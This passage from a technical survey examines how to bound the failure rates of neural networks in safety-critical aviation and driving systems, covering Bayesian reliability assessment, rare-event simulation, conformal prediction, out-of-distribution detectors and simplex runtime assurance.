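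Nobody believes that every value of p is equally likely, and the exact shape of a prior is hard to defend. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that p is below 10⁻³", and calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of p. The same claim about the next 46 demands then required between 39,294 and 46,861 failure-free demands, depending on the boundaries between the ranges. With one failure, the total rose to between about 52,000 and 63,000.

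Caution about the prior therefore makes the test longer, and only a strong, well-founded prior makes it shorter, sometimes by a lot. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a program has no faults. Salako and Muhammad's formula for this case implies that after any long run without failures, the program has at least a 97% chance of handling the same number of demands again without failing. Without a prior belief, the chance is 50%.

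A single failure rules out the belief that the system is perfect. Developers may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero, but Salako and Muhammad cite an older result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep counting the failure and assume the repair changed nothing. Even that assumption may be too optimistic for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight and introduce new failures.

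The method works much better for some networks than for others. If a verifier has proved that a small collision-avoidance network stays within tolerance of a trusted table over its whole ODD, an assessor has good reason to think the network may be fault-free, and a moderate test adds real confidence. Camera networks have no comparable proof. Their developers could use the service records of earlier networks from the same process, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record gives little confidence. After n successes in n projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five.

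### Simulating rare failures

Ordinary random simulation wastes nearly all its runs on uneventful cases. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the test than in service, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum over failures of (probability density in service / probability density in the test)

Suppose a landing system fails whenever a crosswind from the left is more than five standard deviations above the mean, which happens in about one landing in 3.5 million. Ordinary simulation would take about 350 million runs to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%. If the testers instead centre the simulated wind on five standard deviations above the mean, half the runs fail. They then give each failure a tiny weight to correct for the oversampling, and about 570 runs give the same precision.

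Suppose that equally strong winds from the right also cause failures. The shifted test would almost never generate those winds, so the estimate would be half the true value, and the results would not reveal the error. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) develops a method for problems with several separate failure regions. Perception networks probably have many such regions (low sun, wet tarmac, unusual paint), and nobody has a list of them.

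*Multilevel splitting* reaches rare failures in stages. A test program keeps the tenth of its runs that come closest to failure, creates variations of them, keeps the closest tenth of those, and so on. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, reach a failure rate of one in a million after several thousand runs. The method requires a measure of closeness to failure, such as the distance between two aircraft or the margin between the network's top two answers. It works poorly for failures that have no near misses around them.

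*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of these techniques to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random simulation had found none. It then grouped the failures statistically and traced the groups to particular flaws in perception. These results are very useful to developers, but an assessor making a claim about the failure rate would also need to know how much of the total failure probability the search had missed.

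*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a bound that holds for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee has two layers: a limit on the failure probability, and a stated confidence that the random samples were not misleading. Both layers concern the simulated world. The real failure rate is

failures the simulator can reproduce + failures it cannot

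and only real operation can put a limit on the second term. If a simulation gives 10⁻⁹ and the only real evidence is 100,000 clean landings, the supported claim is still about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per landing. A developer could justify a lower figure only with separate evidence that the simulator reproduces nearly all the causes of failure.

### Combining robustness with frequency of use

Local robustness measures and test profiles each provide half of a failure rate. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine them by dividing the input space into small cells. If qᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies, then:

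p = q₁λ₁ + q₂λ₂ + … + q_mλ_m

They estimate each qᵢ from operational data and each λᵢ by sampling inputs within the cell. If a verifier has proved part of a cell robust, that part can count as free of errors, so local proofs can be used in the reliability estimate.

The formula is exact, but the estimates that go into it can be badly wrong. Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial data sets with only two inputs, so they could divide the whole input space into 62,500 or 250,000 cells.

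| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated p | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

If the data follow the profile of use, as the method assumes, the test error is an estimate of p. The supposed upper limits on p are below this estimate in all three cases, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. A likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no data. Their correct label is unknown, so the method takes the network's most common answer there as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no errors.

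Images make this problem much worse because almost every cell is empty. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a short list of features, estimate the profile over those features, and evaluate only a sample of regions around known examples, which took about seven seconds per region for CIFAR-10. The estimate therefore gives little information about inputs far from all the examples, where a safety assessor would most expect failures.

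### Generalisation bounds

EASA's request for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" refers to a branch of theory that tries to predict the error on new data from the error on the training data. The simplest result is of a type called PAC (probably approximately correct). If training on n independent examples could have produced any of N different networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

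The bound includes the ln N term because the network was chosen to fit the data. A network with 561 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32 × 561) possible versions, so ln N is about 12,400. With a million examples and δ = 5%, the true error can exceed the training error by at most 7.9 percentage points. For VGG16, with 138 million weights, the same calculation gives 3,900 percentage points, which rules out nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

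Tighter versions, called PAC-Bayes bounds, replace ln N with a measure of how far training moved the network from a starting point that the developers chose without using the same data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues combined this idea with network compression in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). Their best upper bounds on error were about 17% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet, obtained by using part of the training data to choose the starting point. These results are impressive as theory, because most earlier bounds for networks of that size were too loose to guarantee anything, but they are of no use for a safety target.

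Better theory won't remove this limit. Even if training could have produced only one network, and it made no errors on n examples, we could conclude at 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). A generalisation bound must be weaker because it has to allow for many possible networks. Its practical benefit is that developers don't need to set aside test data, but in safety-critical work they have to do so anyway. Testing on 10,000 fresh images limits the gap between measured and true error to about 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. EASA could reasonably accept a test-set bound like this for its objective.

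### Calibration and conformal prediction

A network's outputs often include a confidence, such as "runway, 99%". The network is *calibrated* if answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Developers can improve calibration by rescaling the confidences on a separate set of examples, but the number of examples limits how low an error rate they can verify. To show that answers with the highest confidence are wrong less than once in 100,000 times, they would need 300,000 such answers without an error.

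*Split conformal prediction* turns any confidence, calibrated or not, into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system outputs a set of answers that should contain the right one. With 999 calibration examples and a target of 1% misses, the procedure is:

1. Give each calibration example a score, for instance 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct answer. A high score means that the network did badly.
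2. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set omits the correct answer only if that rank is among the top ten, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution, but it does require conditions to stay the same. Variants of the method exist for changing conditions.

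The 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets. With a single set of 999 examples, the true miss rate is typically between 0.7% and 1.3%, and it has a 5% chance of exceeding about 1.6%. A developer who wants 95% confidence in a rate below 1% needs to use the 995th score as the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger.

It is also an average over cases. If 1% of landings are in fog, the system could miss the correct answer on half of them and on 0.5% of the others, and still meet the target. Calibrating separately for fog would fix that problem but would require collecting enough foggy examples.

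The larger weakness for safety is that the guarantee covers the overall miss rate, not the rate of dangerous errors. Suppose a detector must choose between "runway clear" and "runway blocked", but outputs both on 90% of frames. Those outputs are always correct but give the pilot no information. If all the misses fall on the other 10% of frames, an overall miss rate of 1% means that one in ten of the detector's definite answers is wrong. The guarantee also gives both kinds of error the same weight, although reporting "blocked" when the runway is clear causes a go-around, while reporting "clear" when it is blocked could destroy the aircraft.

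Conformal prediction, like ordinary testing, needs more examples as the target failure rate gets stricter. Setting a threshold for a miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration examples, a rate of 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion. Conformal prediction is therefore most useful for deciding when to hand an unclear case to a person or another system, but it cannot show that the network handles the remaining cases safely.

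### A proposed certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage scheme that would make statistical tests a basis for legal approval. An authority sets the acceptable failure probability, and the developer tests the network against it. To test a whole category, such as "pedestrian detected", the developer uses gRoMA, an extension of Levy and Perl's RoMA method. gRoMA draws random images from the category and keeps those that the network classifies correctly. It then uses RoMA to estimate how often random changes to each image would make the network fail, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average may be from the true one.

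They illustrate this with a car's emergency braking camera and the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. The target becomes a budget, divided among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The example is an outline of the procedure and gives neither a measured failure rate nor a sample size, although Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of t at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires:

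n = ln(100)/(2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹, n is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. A sharper inequality could reduce n to about 4.6 billion, the same number the clean-run rule gives at 99% confidence. Both figures treat 10⁻⁹ as a probability per image. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is far stricter, because a camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour.

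The choice of images is a more basic problem. gRoMA starts from correctly classified images, so it excludes pedestrians whom the network misses even without alterations. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians this way, the certificate could still report a failure probability close to zero. gRoMA measures how stable the network's correct answers are, but a braking system also needs a limit on how often the network is wrong.

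RoMA assumes that confidence scores are normally distributed. When a statistical test rejects this assumption, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of input changes until it holds, or checking every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems. They also report that RoMA's estimates were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points for a language model given input with typing errors, even though the scores were not normally distributed. But the failure rates in that test were about 5% to 6%, so the result does not support estimates near 10⁻⁹.

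The first stage of the proposal is worth keeping. If an authority fixes the failure probability, the conditions and the sampling rules before the test, a developer cannot adjust them afterwards to suit the network, and anybody can repeat the test. This stage would work today for targets of around 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per demand.

### Checking a simulator against a fleet

Claims of failure rates somewhat below that level will probably depend on simulation, so the most useful result would show whether simulators predict rare failures correctly. Aviation could test this without adding risk. Developers would first publish the failure rate their simulator predicts for a runway detector in each kind of weather and light. An airline would then install the detector, which would record its answers during normal landings without influencing the aircraft. Satellite positioning and surveyed runway coordinates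 would supply the correct answers afterwards.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each landing four times a day, makes nearly 1.5 million landings a year. If the predicted failure rate were 10⁻⁵ per landing, about 15 failures should occur, and a count of 60 would discredit the simulator. The causes would matter as much as the count, since a single failure of a kind the simulator cannot produce would show that its list of failure types is incomplete. If the predictions held for several networks and several airlines, regulators would have grounds to accept simulated evidence for rates around 10⁻⁵ in similar functions. No fleet could check a prediction of 10⁻⁹ this way, so a function with that target would have to rely on other parts of the system to catch most of the network's errors.

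## What can be bounded when inputs leave the training distribution?

The mix of inputs in service never exactly matches the mix in the test. An airline may open a route to a foggier airport, or a stone may scratch the camera's lens. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Five kinds matter for a safety argument, because the test data provide much more information about some than about others.

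| What changes | Example for a runway camera | Did the test data contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often familiar conditions occur | Fog on 10% of landings instead of 1% | Yes, in other proportions |
| The conditions themselves | Volcanic ash in the air | No |
| The kinds of object | A drone on the runway, when the labels cover only aircraft and vehicles | No, and no label fits it |
| The sensor | A scratched lens or a loose mount | Usually not |
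| Nothing, but the data missed something | A permitted but rare style of runway marking | No, although the ODD includes it |

In most of these cases, the correct answer for any given image stays the same and only the mix of images changes. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. In a *concept shift*, the correct answer changes too. If an airport closes a runway but leaves its markings as they were, the correct answer for the same picture changes from "safe to land" to "unsafe to land", and no program can detect the closure from the picture alone.

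Some faults are hard to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 is plausible on both scales, so a simple range check would accept it.

### "Outside the ODD", "out of distribution" and "wrong"

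Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe to distinguish these three descriptions, which people often treat as equivalent. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training pictures. The network may also misread a sign that the training set covers well, because training settled on weights that work best on average.

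A network often handles unfamiliar inputs correctly and gets some familiar ones wrong. This matters when engineers judge a runtime monitor, the component that checks a network during operation and raises an alarm. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments on popular image data sets that a monitor can be very good at recognising unfamiliar inputs and still give a false impression of safety. It recommends counting how many of the network's wrong answers the monitor rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same test and points out that even the training set usually contains examples that the network misclassifies.

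Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images and found that only 64% fell within the range of positions and angles of a normal approach. A detector trained on the full set would treat the other 36% as familiar, although the system should never operate at those positions and angles.

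### How far can the risk rise?

The risk is the average loss, where the loss for each input lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. The *total variation distance* d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The network is wrong" is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most d:

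risk in service ≤ test risk + d

This limit holds for any network. If d compares only the inputs, the limit needs an extra term for the share of inputs whose correct answer has changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a classic theorem of this kind, but its distance is twice d, so its limit is looser than necessary.

The limit is nearly useless for a target error rate of 10⁻⁴. Suppose tests have established an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the shift. If fog becomes slightly more common, on 1.1% of landings instead of 1%, d is already 10⁻³, or 20 times the allowance. Measuring d is also difficult. If a program can tell test images from service images with accuracy a, given equal numbers of each, then d is at least 2a − 1. So d can be below 5 × 10⁻⁵ only if no possible program could do this with more than 50.0025% accuracy. A speck of dust in the same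 corner of every service image could make d equal to 1, even if that corner has no effect on the network's output.

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) says that total variation distance tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from samples. Researchers usually address this by considering only the differences that a chosen family of classifiers can detect. This restricted distance can be estimated, but not nearly well enough for a safety target. The theorem's allowance for sampling error depends on the family's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million images from each source, the allowance is about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 2.

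A second kind of limit works better when familiar conditions merely become more or less common. If no input is more than w times as likely in service as in the test, each error can count at most w times as much, so:

risk in service ≤ w × test risk

When fog rises from 1% to 10% of landings, the ratio w is 10, so the developer needs a test error rate below 10⁻⁵ to meet a target of 10⁻⁴. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 tests without an error, which is expensive but possible. The ratios for different conditions can multiply, however. If fog, darkness and wet tarmac each become three times as common and occur independently, w is 27 for a landing on a wet, foggy night.

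*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit from the Hellinger distance H, which compares the square roots of the two probability densities and runs from 0 to 1. For a rare error with test rate e and a small shift, the limit is about (√e + √2 × H)². It requires only that the loss has a maximum, and the paper applies it to large ImageNet classifiers. The table compares the limits for a test error rate of 0.005% and a target of 0.01%. The comparison assumes that both foggy and clear images look the same in service as in the test.

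| Change in service | Limit from w | Limit from H | Limit from d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on 1.1% of landings instead of 1% | 0.0055% | 0.014% | 0.105% |
| Fog on 10% of landings instead of 1% | 0.05% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| 1% of landings in a condition never tested | none | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Only one entry meets the target. The bottom row also shows why these limits are so uninformative about new kinds of input. There, w gives no limit because the new condition previously had zero probability. The limits from H and d still hold, but only because they allow for the network being wrong on every new input.

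### Small changes to every image

Total variation treats a slightly brighter picture as an entirely different one. The *Wasserstein distance* W instead measures how far inputs have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives this limit:

risk in service ≤ test risk + 2KW + λ

K is the most the network's output can change when the input moves by one unit, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of the permitted kind can achieve on the two distributions. A developer cannot measure λ without correct labels for inputs seen in service.

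Suppose a new camera makes every value in a 224 by 224 colour image two levels brighter. With values scaled from 0 to 1, each image moves an ℓ2 distance of 3.0, so W is 3.0. To keep 2KW below 5 × 10⁻⁵, K would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The network's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, could then differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points between an all-black image and an all-white one, so the network could not detect anything.

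K is also hard to find. Weber and colleagues note that computing it exactly for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and that certificates of this type become intractable or empty for large networks. Estimating W can require too many samples. In the theorem that *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* relies on, the number needed for a precision of ε grows like (1/ε)^(d+2), where d is the number of inputs. With ε = 0.1, that is around 10⁷ for a network with five inputs and 10¹⁵⁰⁵³⁰ for a small colour image, before multiplying by a constant. The Wasserstein limit might therefore help with small control networks, but it is of little use for networks that process camera images.

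### Reweighting a conformal guarantee

Split conformal prediction, which outputs a set of answers and limits how often the set omits the right one, normally requires the data in service to resemble the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) relaxes this requirement by weighting each calibration score by how many times as likely its input is in service as in calibration. It then sets the threshold so that the scores above it carry a share of the total weight no larger than the permitted omission rate.

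If ten of 999 calibration landings were in fog, but fog makes up 10% of landings in service, each foggy score gets a weight of about 10 and each of the others about 0.91. These weights restore the promised miss rate, but *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes the actual miss rate vary more. By the usual formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the effective sample size here is about 550.

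The new input also counts towards the total weight, but its score is unknown. If fog rose to 11% of landings, a single foggy input would carry more than 1% of the total. To guarantee a miss rate of 1%, the system would then have to output every possible answer whenever it was foggy, which is formally safe but gives the pilot no useful information.

The guarantee holds only if the correct answer for each input has not changed, the calibration source could have produced every input that occurs in service, and the developer knows the weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the second condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds the method on a known ratio, but in practice developers have to estimate it from unlabelled images recorded in service.

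Recent work has reduced how much rare but large weights weaken coverage guarantees. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) discusses a case in which a small group of inputs becomes about 21 times as likely, growing from roughly one input in 2,000 to one in 100, while the rest barely change. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is as weak as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. The effective sample size falls by only about 17%, so a finer analysis can improve the guarantee considerably. The paper also gives a certificate that allows for estimated weights. These results do not help with volcanic ash if the calibration set contains no examples of it.

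All these results suggest dividing the problem. Let ν be the share of service inputs that belong to kinds the test never contained, and let w apply to everything else. Then:

risk in service ≤ w × test risk + ν

Testing can reduce the term w × test risk. The developer can only reduce ν by extending the data or detecting new kinds of input in operation.

### How a detector recognises an unfamiliar input

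According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, ensuring that inputs fit the distribution identified during development is an "essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to do this during operation by scoring each input and raising an alarm if the score is beyond a threshold. Hodge and colleagues review dozens of these methods, most of which build on one of four ideas.

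| Detector | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability the network gives to its top answer | Networks can be very confident about strange inputs |
| Energy | The overall size of the network's raw scores | Sees only what the network's final layer reports |
| Feature distance | Distance from the average training example of a class, in units of the usual spread | Assumes that each class forms a simple, rounded cluster |
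| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the closest training examples | Must store and search many examples |

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each answer and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence depends only on the differences between scores, while the energy depends on their size:

confidence = largest eᶻ / (sum of all eᶻ)
energy = −ln(sum of all eᶻ)

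Suppose a familiar runway gets scores of 9 for "runway" and 1 for "no runway", and an unfamiliar scene gets 1 and −7. The two scores differ by 8 in both cases, so the confidence is 99.97% each time. The energies are −9.0 and −1.0, and a threshold of −5 would separate them. The threshold works only if unfamiliar inputs produce small scores, which training does not guarantee.

The two distance methods usually compare images by their features, which are the values in one of the network's later layers, because comparing raw pixels would mostly measure brightness and position. But training tends to preserve only the features that help with the network's task. If a runway detector's training never required distinguishing ash from haze, its features may be the same for both, and distances computed from those features can't be used to detect the ash.

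Developers can set the threshold using familiar data alone, for instance so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. This determines the false-alarm rate, but the miss rate depends on inputs nobody has collected. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes such scores as heuristics that correlate with perception faults but have no formal guarantee.

### When is detection possible at all?

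A detector trained on familiar examples must reject inputs from a distribution it has never seen. If the same image can come from both the familiar and the novel source, no detector can always classify it correctly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, under fairly mild conditions, detection remains impossible even when the two sources never produce the same input. In that setting, fully connected networks can succeed only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

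Digital images form a finite set, but the theorems for finite sets are of little practical help. They require a family of detectors that can draw almost any boundary between possible images, and even a small colour image has 256 to the power of 150,528 possible versions. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. They are more hopeful about detecting images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training set.

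Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify additional assumptions that are enough to make OOD detection learnable. They distinguish learning that eventually succeeds from learning where the developer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

| Assumption | Can a detector succeed eventually? | Is the number of examples known in advance? |
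|---|---|---|
| Novel and familiar inputs never coincide | Not in general | No |
| They stay more than a distance τ apart | Yes | If the familiar inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | If the familiar inputs fill a region of limited size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs have a density over a region without dents or holes | Yes | No |

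Under the assumption of a gap τ, every novel input is further than τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts an input only if it is within τ of some training example therefore never accepts a novel one. This is in effect a nearest-neighbour detector. It can raise false alarms by rejecting familiar inputs, but these become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

The weak point for a safety case is the gap that the theorem requires between familiar and novel inputs. Haze thickens into fog and lenses get dirty gradually, so some novel images are arbitrarily close to familiar ones. The number of examples needed is the other obstacle. Covering a region at ten steps per input takes about 100,000 examples with five inputs and 10 billion with ten. The theorem could be useful for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, or for detecting sudden sensor faults that produce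 readings far from normal. For cameras, the theory explains why detectors work on some benchmarks, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for any product.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose 1% of inputs are novel and the network misclassifies half of them. Without a monitor, novelty causes an error rate of 0.5%. If the monitor misses 5% of novel inputs, the rate of undetected errors is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 0.025%

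and if it misses 50%, the rate is 0.25%. Even the better monitor leaves two and a half times the target of 10⁻⁴. To meet the target it would have to miss no more than 2%, and that would use up the whole budget, with nothing left for errors on familiar inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor is as likely to miss an input the network gets wrong as one it gets right. That may be optimistic, because an image that produces ordinary activations in the network's later layers may well lead both the network and a monitor that reads those layers to err. In the worst case, the network is wrong on every novel input that the monitor misses, and the undetected error rate doubles to 0.05% or 0.5%. The figure that matters for safety is therefore the share of *errors* that the monitor misses.

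A developer can always reduce misses by making the monitor more sensitive, but this can also increase false alarms. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 1,800 false alarms an hour. If 1% of frames were novel and the monitor detected 95% of them, it would raise 950 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones in every 100,000 frames, so about five alarms in six would be false. Pilots would soon stop paying attention to them. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of one in 36,000 frames.

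Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than it would if frames were independent, because an unusual roof that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next two as well. With independent frames, three successive false alarms would occur about 4.5 times an hour. Waiting for three frames also delays every genuine alarm, and an alarm reduces the risk only if the pilot or another system still has time to act.

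### What the York review found

Hodge and colleagues sort detection methods by the development stage where they can help, from checking the training data to monitoring the finished system. They recommend that engineers set a measurable requirement for the detector at the start, such as a false-alarm rate of X% at a detection rate of Y%, because "a robust detector" gives developers no target. This is sound advice, but the detection rate is meaningful only for a specified set of novel inputs.

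Hodge and colleagues' main criticism is that many researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, and the detector may raise an alarm over something irrelevant. In one example, a robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a general-purpose detector may raise an alarm because of the colour. Hodge and colleagues would like detectors to ignore features that are irrelevant to the task. That would reduce false alarms, but somebody would then have to show that the ignored features are irrelevant, which is the shortcut problem.

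The cited comparisons do not favour any particular method. One tested five scoring methods on new conditions and new classes. None was best on every data set, though plain confidence did best overall. Another tested 20 detectors on networks whose training labels contained errors. Performance clearly fell, and many detectors could not separate familiar images that the network had misclassified from unfamiliar ones. That confusion may do little harm if the aim is to reject wrong answers, but it shows that a detection score is weak evidence of what the detector has learned.

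Hodge and colleagues also found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst-case time, which engineers need to know for a real-time system. They regard detecting inputs that differ only slightly from the training data as an open problem, and they note that standard benchmarks exist mainly for images.

### Three monitors on a landing camera

Dario and colleagues, who include engineers from Thales, tested three kinds of monitor on the same aviation task. A small object detector, YOLOv5-n, had to draw a box around the runway. They fine-tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any box that did not overlap it closely enough. The monitors worked as follows:

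- The *ODD monitor* checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach, using data from other sensors.
- The *OOD monitor* measured four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected it if any was extreme compared with the training images.
- The *model-scope monitor* looked at values just before the network's output and rejected those outside the ranges that had accompanied correct detections.

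The table gives shares of all 2,212 images, except for the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
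| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues take the cumulative gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The last column is less encouraging, because the three monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 percentage points of errors, compared with their 9.7. Of the answers that passed all three, 17.7% were still wrong. Only the model-scope monitor did much better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

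A second experiment added brightness, blur, frosted blur, fog or noise to the test images at three levels of severity. At the highest level of brightness, the network's error rate was 60.5%, and the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. That is a reasonable response to a badly degraded camera, as long as the degradation is rare.

Frosted blur at the middle level is more worrying. It nearly doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as before the blur, and missed about 85% of the errors. The blur evidently changed something the network relied on without making any of the four measured properties unusual. The ODD monitor could not have detected the blur, because it checked only position and attitude. It would not have detected the fog either, even though the system's ODD explicitly excludes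 fog.

Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, so better ones probably exist. They conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use. The error rates among accepted images suggest that the monitors also miss too many errors. Still, the study evaluates all three monitors by their effect on the network's errors, and more papers on detection should do the same.

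### What would support a claimed miss rate?

A claim that a monitor misses 2% of errors on novel inputs has no meaning unless it specifies which novel inputs and how often each kind occurs. The National Academies call for public benchmark data for detecting both novelty and departures from the operational domain. They also warn that designers find it hard to anticipate how novelty will arise, which they consider a key challenge for systems in open environments.

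For a stated list of hazards, ordinary statistics can bound the share of errors that a monitor misses. An independent team could compile the list from incident reports, maintenance records of camera faults, and weather missing from the training data, and withhold it from the developers until they have set the monitor's threshold. By the rule of three, if the monitor catches all of 150 independent errors, its miss rate is below 2% with 95% confidence. But even 15,000 frames of fog, ash and a cracked lens provide very little evidence about how the monitor handles a fourth kind of hazard. The safety case would therefore need to include a separate miss rate for each listed hazard and the false-alarm rate in normal operation, with no claim about unlisted hazards.

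The recorded landings proposed for checking simulators could also help estimate the risk from causes of failure nobody thought of. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose a fleet records 1.5 million landings, and engineers use satellite positions to find every case in which the network was wrong and the monitor gave no warning. They sort these failures by cause and find 30 causes that occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next landing will bring an undetected failure from a new cause is then 30 in 1.5 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁵.

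That would be a fifth of a 10⁻⁴ budget. The estimate requires no theory of what the detector has learned, but it does depend on landings being reasonably independent and the world staying much the same. A volcanic eruption would break the first condition by affecting hundreds of landings at once, and a new kind of aircraft or runway lighting would break the second. An operator would have to keep recording data and recalculating the figure for as long as the network was in service.

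## Can the surrounding system limit the harm of a wrong output?

Engineers have long built dependable systems from less dependable parts. Many would rather design a system so that a neural network's errors do no harm than try to prove that the network makes no errors. This can work if the rest of the system can reliably detect a dangerous output and take a safe action instead.

### A simple controller in reserve

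The best-known arrangement is the *simplex architecture*, a form of runtime assurance. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller (here, the network), a simple safe controller that engineers can check by conventional means, and a monitor that selects which of the two acts. The safe controller only has to keep the system out of danger, not do the network's job.

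Suppose a network drives a train towards a red signal, and the safe controller can only brake. At speed v and braking deceleration b, the train needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Braking can still prevent an overrun if the distance d to the signal is at least v²/(2b). The states that meet this condition form the recoverable set.

The monitor has to act before the train leaves this set, because the network stays in control until the next check. If checks are T seconds apart and the train can accelerate by at most a, the monitor may leave the network in control only if

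d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

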